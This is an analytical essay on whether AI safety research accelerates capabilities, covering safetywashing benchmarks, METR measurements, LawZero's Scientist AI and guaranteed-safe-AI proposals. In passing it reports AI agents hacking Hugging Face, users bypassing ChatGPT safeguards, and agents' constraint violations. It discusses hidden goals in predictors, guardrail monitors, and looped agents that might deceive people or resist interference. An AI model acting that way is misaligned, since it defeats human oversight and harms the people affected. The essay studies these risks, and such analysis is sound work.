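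Defenders of the laboratories can argue that frontier companies would exist anyway, and that it is better if their leaders fear what they build. Such leaders hire safety researchers, give them access to the newest models and may stop when something goes wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI publicly slowed its work for safety reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions in his newsletter, thezvi. One person called for tools to help laboratories and countries coordinate, and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he was glad the company was taking these steps.

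This is some evidence that practice at the frontier has changed, but it doesn't show that the founders' beliefs caused the change. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face only a month before, and a company with no history of concern about AI might also have slowed down after that. Another commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes thought most of the people at OpenAI who worried about losing control of AI had already left, and so was surprised that it went first. The case for crediting the founders would be stronger if a safety-minded laboratory stopped without first having an accident, while its competitors carried on.

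### Interpretability and new architectures

Interpretability researchers study how a network arrives at its output. In 2022 a team at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. If "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" appears again later, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely to come next. The team argued that much of an LLM's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt comes from this mechanism.

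People designing alternatives to the Transformer found that useful. The paper that introduced H3, a design from late 2022, used a small task based on induction heads to find weaknesses in an existing family of alternatives, then added components to fix them. The paper that introduced Mamba a year later also tested its design on an induction-head task and credited the Anthropic team for the task. It credited earlier designs in the same family, including H3, for the architecture itself.

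So these designers got a good test from interpretability and, for H3, a hint about what to build. They would probably have managed without it, since H3's designers also used associative recall, an older task that tests much the same ability and did not come from safety research. The speed-up looks small because these designs have not replaced the Transformer, but this kind of work gives a clearer picture of why one architecture beats another, which an inventor of a new paradigm needs.

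### Do safety scores measure safety?

In each of these cases, what people called safety work also made AI more useful. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much safety and capability overlap. They define safetywashing as presenting capability gains as safety progress.

Ren and colleagues first gave each model a capabilities score based on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test's scores to have the same mean and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. A model's capabilities score is its value on this combination, which explained about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant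 safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if they are identical and −100% if one reverses the other.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
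| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

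For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are tests of ability, and a company could raise its "safety" score on them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the benchmarks have this problem, including those for following human preferences, which is what researchers developed RLHF for.

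How a property is measured can matter more than which property it is. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the error in calibration to a second term, p(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. Lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always has 60% confidence scores 0.24, while one that is right 90% of the time and always has 90% confidence scores 0.09, although neither has any calibration error. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

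Later work has mostly measured how models behave instead of what they know, and it has found that more capable models are not much safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and reluctance to use dangerous capabilities. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine models with their successors and found that misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four, including a rise of 22.8 percentage points for Grok. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that the most capable models often had lower safety scores. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but its average score for avoiding harm was 0.09 lower.

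Correlations of this kind can change as more models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Average accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with scores on a standard knowledge test. Accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at 0.85 across the first nine models, but at only 0.16 across the full set. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on R-Judge's headline score. Ren and colleagues tested only 26 chat models, many from the same few families, so their moderate correlations could shift in the same way, though their correlations above 80% are less likely to disappear.

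These studies show that people can mistake capability for safety, but not that safety research has sped up AI. If scores on a safety benchmark rise with capability, researchers have a reason to work on capability, but the correlation does not show whether any of them did. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) nevertheless proposes that a fund should pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability is below a set limit. This rule would exclude some valuable work, because a safety property that improves with capability is still worth having. Ren and colleagues say only that researchers should prioritize problems that larger models will not solve by themselves.

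The results also provide little evidence about a new paradigm, because Ren and colleagues compared language models that learned by imitating text. Their correlations may not hold for agents that learn from reward. They reject "abstract top-down verbal arguments with multiple deductive steps" as a guide to AI safety and want measurements instead. Byrnes's case against brain-like AGI is an argument of the type they reject. But nobody can benchmark a system that does not exist, and Ren and colleagues accept that speculation can help identify how future systems might fail.

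### Could safety measures make the eventual failure worse?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", go further and argue that safety work may do harm even when it succeeds. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. A metre or so up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her to climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now. Their argument about AI has four premises:

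1. A safety failure will happen at some point. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

We should therefore not provide the safety measures. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not grow more dangerous over time.

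Safety measures can increase the expected damage from AI if failure is certain to happen eventually and the damage it would do grows without limit. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of failing in any year, and the damage from a failure starts at 1 unit and grows by 10% a year. On average, the first failure does about 1.7 units of damage. A safety measure that halves the yearly chance of failure raises this average to 10 units, because the rare failures that come very late are enormous. If the danger instead ends after ten years, either because researchers have solved the problem or because people have stopped building such systems, the same measure lowers the expected damage from 1.2 units to about 0.96, and the chance of any failure from 89% to 65%.

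Optimists deny that failure is certain and expect safety to improve faster than danger. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people and devices, that it gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, and that a brief lapse is enough for disaster even if safety and danger are evenly matched on average. These are good reasons to doubt that AI could stay safe for ever while growing more powerful without limit. They are weaker against someone who wants to use the time to find a solution or to stop.

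Others object that the first failure is the wrong thing to measure. People may learn from it, AI may do enough good beforehand to make up for it, or a catastrophe may be coming whatever anyone does, so we should at least prevent smaller disasters before then. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety work makes the first failure worse, it will make later failures worse too, and that the benefits are too speculative to rely on. They find the last objection complicated, but one of their replies is about acceleration. An AI that seems safe will attract more funding, which may bring the catastrophe closer.

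The remaining option is to limit the damage that failures cause. The philosophers think this faces the same obstacles, and add that such measures may spread failures over a wider range of dates. If damage grows steeply over time, the added harm from later failures outweighs the harm avoided when others happen earlier. They make an exception for measures that both prevent failures and limit their damage, like handles fixed to a rock face, which make the climb safer and give a falling climber something to grab.

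The argument's strict definition of failure leaves out the possibility of learning from less harmful accidents. No one died when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, yet OpenAI slowed down a month later. If accidents that kill no one can prompt a response, people can be warned without giving up safety measures. The argument does apply to measures that hide warnings, as RLHF can when it removes only the bad behaviour that raters notice. Developers would then build more capable systems with more confidence than they should have.

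*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a different side effect of safety research. Some alignment techniques may increase the danger of misuse, because an AI that reliably does what its operator wants is also more useful to an operator who wants to do harm. The paper recommends that alignment papers include a short assessment of that danger, and that researchers look for methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving operators fine control.

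### The cost of holding back

*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* argues that people in alignment now care more about slowing AI than about making it go well. Almost anything can count as speeding AI up, directly or indirectly, so the fear of doing so keeps them from acting. It also argues that when people worried about AI avoid working at AI companies, only unworried people are left to run them, and that researchers who keep their results to themselves slow one another down.

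The post's author suggested in the comments that the imbalance has psychological causes. People fear making things worse more than they value making them better, and they feel responsible for what they do but not for what they fail to do. They therefore doubt a vague benefit, such as lending credibility to concern about AI, but believe in an equally vague harm, such as the chance that a capabilities paper brings AGI sooner. One commenter replied that people should weigh each case on its merits, because some projects bring AI much closer while adding almost no safety.

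Neither side has much evidence. Outsiders can't know whether researchers withheld an idea that would have solved part of the alignment problem, so they can't judge MIRI's long-standing secrecy about some of its work. The harm from publishing is only slightly easier to see. We know who cited the induction heads paper, but estimates of how much RLHF sped up the arrival of AGI are guesses that range from a few days to a couple of months.

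Those guesses are still useful. RLHF is probably the most commercially important technique to come out of alignment research, and even its critics estimate that it sped up AI by weeks. Most safety results will have a far smaller effect, and a researcher who drops a promising one for fear of speeding up AI is probably making a mistake. The exception is work that has to happen in sequence. If a solution needs ten years of steps that each depend on the last, and AGI is ten years away, losing even a few months matters, and extra researchers can't make up for them.

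Founding a laboratory differs from publishing a paper because it brings in money, staff and competitors for years afterwards. Some of OpenAI's founders came to regret this but could not undo it. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence are much more like OpenAI in 2015 than like a paper on RLHF, so the small estimates for RLHF are no guide to how much these companies might speed up AI.

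## Does the argument hold if language models become dangerous first?

Byrnes's complaint against the inventors assumes that LLMs will not become dangerous before a new paradigm does. In 2025 he wrote that no extra training, reinforcement learning or surrounding software would turn an LLM into a superintelligence, "not soon, not ever". In 2026 he said he had never published a full case for this claim and did not plan to.

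In June 2026 he withdrew the word "plateau", which he had used for LLMs in a 2023 essay. He now compares them instead to chess programs, which beat their predecessors every year or two but will never take over the world. He thinks LLMs may keep improving at some things but always be bad at others that matter more. He also granted that LLMs might be able to kill everyone without becoming superintelligent, though he would bet against it.

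The new wording is harder to test because it could be true even if scores keep rising. Byrnes's best test is still whether an AI can build a billion-dollar company without human help. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* he writes that today's LLMs fall "wildly, comically short" of that.

### The measurements of late 2026

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR could say only that the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with a new set of tasks on November 20, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish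 a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Suppose that building Byrnes's company takes one founder five years. That is about 250 working weeks, or eight doublings from one week. At the current rate, those doublings would take 29 months and end in spring 2029. The estimate is generous to LLMs, since a real company also needs the work of many other people. It also assumes the trend applies to running a company, which is doubtful.

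METR's update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning helps less with such work, because nobody can write a program that checks whether a research direction is good.

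Ramez Naam makes a similar objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI manages much shorter tasks on real work at these companies than METR's chart suggests. The length of task that AI can complete at OpenAI with 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's trend predicts. The gap in task length is stronger evidence than the slower growth, which was measured over only four or five months.

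The strongest recent evidence against Byrnes concerns AI research. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed employees and reviewed internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and says that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at only 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

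The estimate is uncertain because the main index covers tasks that are easy to check and the earlier rate may have been unusually low. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR includes every developer's models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Still, the result surprised people who had expected LLMs to do well. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

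Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development under human supervision, according to the company's September figure. Anthropic used its own models to produce that figure, so METR's estimate deserves more weight. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people remain in control and use the models mainly as research assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

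Cunningham and co-authors found in September that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Suppose each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring a further improvement g times as large. If g is below 1, the improvements shrink and add up to 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g) times the first one, which is twice the first when g = 0.5. The process sustains itself only if g reaches 1. METR's finding that progress has doubled is compatible with either outcome, although METR saw no clear bottleneck for the next 12 months (and said it was not confident about that).

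### Can a language model learn a new subject?

LeCun said in September that LLMs are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. Byrnes agrees, and his *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) gives one of his more precise reasons. In the discussion below the essay, he imagines an LLM trained on text with all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, removed. The LLM then receives a textbook on the subject, but its weights don't change. Byrnes predicts that it could not solve tricky problems that go beyond the book.

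His reason is that a Transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below have computed. A reader must understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. A student spends weeks on each step and her brain changes as she learns, whereas the LLM has to go through the whole chain again for every token it produces.

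One commenter replied that the LLM can write notes to itself. If its upper layers work out what a matrix is, it can write a clear explanation that its lower layers can use from then on. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write notes suited to how it reads. Byrnes answered that such notes are just additional textbook material, and no textbook can teach eigenvectors that fast to a reader who has never seen a matrix.

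Nobody has run this experiment. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a milder test, in which a model has to learn the rules of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. That is much easier than learning a branch of mathematics, but models were still failing at it in March, when the best one scored less than 1%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its standard setup.

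Mathematics is a harder case. On September 8, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, directed by its mathematicians, had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and, like the Riemann hypothesis, carries a $1 million prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports some controversy over the result. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says the paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. If the proof stands, LLMs can help people go well beyond existing knowledge. But Byrnes's claim is about inventing new concepts, and a new proof need not contain any.

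The commenter had another objection, which seems to me the more important one for timing.

AI researchers already have well-developed theories of learning, statistics and computing, and still have plenty to try within them. So an LLM might automate most AI research without ever learning a subject as new to it as linear algebra would be to a model never trained on it. If so, Byrnes could be right about what LLMs lack but wrong about which danger comes first.

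### If LLMs stop short

If LLMs never become a threat to humanity, Byrnes's argument applies in full. The danger would then come from the next paradigm, and anyone who speeds up its discovery would shorten the time to prepare.

If LLMs failed, that would also be a reason to expect AGI to take longer. One reader of Byrnes's 2025 essay argued that people expect AGI soon only because LLMs have done so well. Without LLMs, the reader saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years, since neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its central algorithm. Each inventor would matter more in that world, but the danger would probably be further away.

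### If LLMs become dangerous first

Preparation time ends when the first dangerous systems arrive, whatever paradigm they belong to. If LLMs become dangerous in 2030 and a new paradigm would follow in 2035, an inventor who brings it forward to 2034 takes no time away from preparing for the first danger. Nobody knows the order in advance, so the expected loss depends on the chance that the new paradigm comes first. For someone who puts that chance at 80%, speeding up the new paradigm by a year shortens preparation by almost ten months on average, compared with less than two and a half months at 20%.

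In this case, the people bringing the danger closer are mostly LLM developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A new paradigm would still pose a second danger after LLMs. People might learn to control dangerous LLMs and then face a new paradigm for which their methods are useless. An inventor who brings the new paradigm forward by a year leaves governments and researchers a year less to prepare for it, when they may still be busy with LLMs.

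A safer rival would be most valuable if LLMs became dangerous first, because people would urgently want a replacement. It would have to be ready in time and good enough for companies to switch to it. The same urgency would help designs that are safe only in their inventors' opinion. Byrnes expects researchers working on alternatives to tell campaigners against LLMs that they are on the same side, and that claim would be more persuasive after an LLM disaster.

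### If LLMs invent their own successor

LLMs might also find the next paradigm themselves. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can make progress on deep learning and alignment. In the simple model from earlier, ten human groups, each with a 1% chance of success a year, take ten years on average to make the discovery. If AI researchers add as much effort as 90 more groups, the average wait falls to one year, and losing one human group adds about four days.

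Human inventors would still matter until the AI researchers arrive. If that takes three years, the ten groups have about a 26% chance of making the discovery first. Holding back during those years could gain some time, but holding back for longer would gain very little unless the owners of the AI researchers held back too.

Byrnes does not expect LLMs to invent the new paradigm, because he thinks they will always be worse than people at that kind of research. He puts them in the same category as search engines and PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, which help researchers without replacing them. He also says he is not sure he cares who makes the discovery, because the new paradigm would be just as hard to align either way, and he wants people to work on that problem now.

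The first answer looks weaker after METR's report, since no programming library is known to have doubled a laboratory's rate of progress. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks within the existing paradigm. Its staff found no use for the tests that models designed, which fits Byrnes's view that LLMs lack the judgement to start a new line of research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that, according to METR's findings, AI alone cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models.

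The second answer is a sound reason to study alignment, but it weakens Byrnes's complaint about the inventors. That complaint is about timing, and he accepts that who discovers the paradigm affects when it arrives. If LLMs would soon find the paradigm anyway, LeCun and Silver can do little to hasten it, and most of the responsibility shifts to the companies automating AI research.

LLMs that can invent a paradigm might also help align it. Byrnes welcomes their help but does not expect much from it. METR's results give his doubts some support, because alignment depends heavily on judging arguments that no program can check. If LLMs stay better at checkable work, they will speed up the search for a more capable paradigm more than the research needed to make it safe.

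### Is there still a clear line?

All three cases treat LLMs and the next paradigm as separate, but developers may move gradually from one to the other. Astral Codex Ten compares AI designs to a family tree and asks how far back LLMs and AGI will share an ancestor. LeCun wants to abandon LLMs but keep deep learning, so his branch splits from theirs fairly recently. Gary Marcus, another critic of LLMs, wants to combine deep learning with something else.

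What counts as an LLM can change as developers use more reinforcement learning. One commenter guessed that reinforcement learning took about 20% of the computation used to train current LLM agents, and imagined a future in which it took 80% or 95%. Byrnes replied that by 2026 the term "LLM" already covered systems trained with more and more reinforcement learning. By that usage, a system could still count as an LLM if it got nearly all its ability from trial and error, as the agents he fears would.

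Continual learning raises the same difficulty. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines it as a system improving throughout its existence, and an LLM with a good set of notes might meet that definition. Byrnes has a stricter standard. His examples are AlphaZero and the human brain, which change their own weights or connections, can reach expert level starting from nothing, and discover things that nobody has shown them.

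Some additions fall between the two definitions. In February 2026 the company Sakana published a method in which a second network reads a document and produces a small set of extra weights for an LLM. The LLM can then use the document's contents without having the text in its prompt. Byrnes does not count this as real continual learning, but it does change the model after its original training.

The safety argument depends on particular features of a system, and developers can change these one at a time:

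| System | Gets its abilities mainly by imitating people | Keeps the same weights after testing | Reasons in text that people can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM of 2025 | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| LLM with far more reinforcement learning | Less and less | Yes | Perhaps |
| LLM that updates its weights in use | Yes | No | Mostly |
| LLM that reasons in lists of numbers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brain-like AGI | No | No | No |

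The change in the fourth row might remedy the weakness that Byrnes describes. An LLM that can pass its upper layers' results straight back to the lower ones, as lists of numbers, does not have to put each new idea into words first. One commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed a similar change. It might help LLMs learn new subjects, but it would also remove the written reasoning that overseers now read.

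A company that made all these changes would end up with something close to what Byrnes fears, perhaps without announcing a new paradigm. His objection would then apply to Anthropic and OpenAI as much as to AMI Labs. But one advantage of the gradual route over a sudden discovery is that researchers could test each change on a working system before the company made the next one.

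## What is the case for building a safer paradigm on purpose?

If nobody can make LLMs safe and the companies building them will not stop, holding back other research would only affect which dangerous system arrives first. A design that was safe because of how it worked, and useful enough for companies to adopt, would give them something to switch to. This is the strongest reason to invent a new paradigm deliberately, and someone could accept it while sharing Byrnes's doubts about LeCun's and Silver's designs.

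Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero to build such a design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that current AI is dangerous because of how developers train it. An AI that imitates people may pick up their drive to survive. Reinforcement learning adds incentives to stay switched on and gain resources. More computing power makes such an agent better at finding loopholes in its instructions. Bengio and colleagues want a system whose answers would instead become more accurate with more computing power.

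They also think a safer design would make it easier for governments to cooperate. A country that gives up AI agents today also gives up the medicines and economic growth it hopes they will bring. If a safer system could supply most of these benefits, the country would lose less by signing an agreement. Researchers could also use the system to find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible. An untrustworthy agent used for that work might give them code with a hidden back door.

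Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues add in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that testing alone cannot establish that a powerful AI is safe. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and engineers cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade only after they understood the theory better. LeCun is right that engineers refine their machines as they go, but for bridges this included developing a theory of why they stand up.

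### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions open to it). A fully paralysed person has intelligence and goals but cannot act. LawZero's design, Scientist AI, would have intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to answer a question with a probability.

An LLM learns to repeat people's claims and attitudes. LawZero's approach differs first in the training data, which it would convert into a record of who said what. If a company says on its website that a drug works, the data would contain "the company claims that the drug works", which is true whether or not the drug works. The system would treat the drug's effectiveness as a hidden fact and estimate its probability, because that fact may help explain the claim.

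Suppose 20 out of 100 new drugs work, and companies claim success for 95% of the drugs that work and 80% of those that don't. That makes 19 true claims and 64 false ones, so a claim raises the probability that a drug works from 20% to only 23% (19/83). Suppose an independent trial then gives a good result for 80% of the drugs that work and 5% of the others. A good result raises the probability from 23% to 83%. This calculation applies Bayes' rule, and Scientist AI would approximate it for any question people could put into words.

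*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires that training use a fixed set of data and never reward a prediction for its effects, a condition it calls consequence invariance. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may frighten customers into withdrawing their money, which makes the bank fail. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Scientist AI would receive no such reward, and it would keep no memory between questions in which to store a plan. People could also ask it what would happen to the bank if nobody saw the forecast.

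For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that may be relevant to the answer, such as the steps of a proof. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true and averages over several explanations. People can read the explanations and ask for more detail about any step.

LawZero also wants to use the predictor as a guardrail that would check another AI's proposed actions and block any whose risk of harm is too high. The 2026 paper measures risk in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. If doing nothing leaves a 0.1% chance of harm and the proposed action raises it to 1%, the log-odds rise by about 2.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the action. It would also block an action that raised the chance of harm from one in a billion to one in a hundred million, because the log-odds again rise by about 2.3. The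 threshold therefore strongly affects how often the guardrail interrupts harmless work.

### How strong is the safety proof?

Training that never rewards a prediction for its effects could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at most C × R. To define R, they group all possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share.

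They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a catastrophe requires the predictor to underestimate the danger on 40 separate questions, and a random predictor has a 50% chance of doing so on each. The chance of all 40 errors is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If training made such predictors a thousand times more common, the chance would still be about one in a billion.

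Nobody appears to have measured either number for a real network, and the calculation depends on the 40 errors being independent. A network that had acquired a goal could make all of them for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would still be rare, whatever the cause of its errors, and that nothing in the training would favour it. In 2025 they also argued that hidden goals make a theory longer. Each extra bit halves a theory's initial probability, so adding ten bits of instructions for an agent would make the theory 1,024 times less likely at the start.

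This argument is strongest if the network has to learn the instructions for an agent in addition to everything else. But a good predictor of people already has to represent how they plan and deceive. A harmful goal might need only a small addition to that, though the network would also have to apply the goal to its own answers. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network might give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety, but they expect either the explanations or the pattern of errors to reveal it. LawZero could test that expectation by planting a hidden goal in a small predictor and checking whether auditors find it.

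The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. It defines safety by what the predictor could infer from its data, so it may miss dangers that can't be inferred from that data. Bengio and colleagues state what converting the training data must achieve but give no complete algorithm for doing it. A converter that recorded a company's claim as an observed fact would bring back the problem it was meant to solve.

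### Turning the predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that anyone with a strong predictor can turn it into an agent by putting it in a loop. A short program queries the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carries out that action, adds the result to the next query and repeats. Whoever writes the program sets the goal, but the plan most likely to achieve a difficult goal may still involve deceiving people or stopping them from interfering.

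Bengio and colleagues propose that a second copy of the predictor check each action for harm. This would help a user who wanted a safe agent, but anyone with a copy of the system could remove the check. They therefore say that security measures and laws would have to deal with deliberate misuse.

LawZero is also working on agents. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, says Bengio believes the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The 2026 proof does not cover agents built on the predictor, so that claim would need a separate argument.

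Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, since otherwise the agent could find harmful actions that the guardrail would fail to detect. To protect people from the most powerful agents, LawZero would therefore have to keep up with the companies that build them.

### Where LawZero stands

LawZero launched in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) lists the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among the donors. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, which would be until the end of 2026. LawZero has since announced a grant from the Gates Foundation (LawZero, 2025) and a donation of computing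 resources from Nvidia (LawZero, 2026). AMI Labs' first funding round was more than 30 times LawZero's starting budget.

Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that by July 2026 LawZero had about 40 staff and hoped to reach 100 within a year. It was also seeking money from the Canadian government. Its immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models, and it hopes to work with firms such as the Canadian AI company Cohere. Catherine Saine, a vice-president at LawZero, told Patriquin that it might eventually offer a completely new model as an alternative to ChatGPT.

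LawZero has published much more theory than evidence. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety proof, says the team has proposed experiments to test its assumptions. LawZero's *Research* page describes one experiment on existing language models, in which researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence and asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters often answered perfectly. This helps researchers study whether an AI can tell that someone is training it, but it does not test Scientist AI. LawZero does not appear to have published a test of the full design on any real system.

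### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and his co-authors, who include Bengio and Stuart Russell, assume that people will use powerful AI they do not fully understand. They would release its output only after a separate program had shown that the output was safe. Their proposal has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of an action, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that tries to prove that the AI will meet the specification. If the verifier cannot find a proof, it may still put an upper limit on the probability of failure.

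Suppose a company asks an LLM to translate an old program from C into Rust, a newer programming language. The specification requires the new program to give the same results as the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security holes. The world model describes which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. If the verifier proves that the translation meets the specification, the company does not have to trust the LLM. Finding the proof may take a powerful AI, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it.

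It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. People disagree about what counts as harm, and the effect of advice depends on who follows it. If designers measured harm by hospital visits, a chatbot could meet the specification by telling ill people to stay at home. Dalrymple and colleagues call this Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops working well once it becomes a target.

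To get around the problem, they suggest that designers forbid more than strictly necessary, combine several specifications, or ask an AI to look for cases where two specifications disagree. They also reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do. That is true, but a mathematical proof may make people overconfident, because it covers only the harms included in the specification.

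The world model may be wrong too. If it has a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan of n steps that the verifier has approved is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down.

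Critics object that the world is too complicated to model this accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI would need accurate predictions to carry out a complicated takeover, so if such an AI is possible, a good enough world model must be possible too. But people might be unable to read the AI's own model, and verification requires a model that people can trust. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a readable and accurate model of human behaviour would amount to AGI. They suggest listing everything a person might do and proving that the AI would be safe in every case. That avoids predicting people but could rule out many useful actions, since almost any action can end badly if someone responds foolishly enough.

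A world model detailed enough to check an AI's plans for running a power grid would also help someone plan an attack on the grid. Dalrymple and colleagues expect their methods to protect infrastructure by finding and removing weaknesses, and a model of one grid is less dangerous than a model of the whole world. But a model that covers more situations would also be more useful to a developer who kept the planner and left out the verifier.

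Parts of this approach already work. Engineers have built models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or can control most of the conditions. But nobody appears to have produced a comparable guarantee for a general-purpose agent that interacts freely with people. When the paper came out, Dalrymple was already leading Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on this approach at ARIA, a British government research agency.

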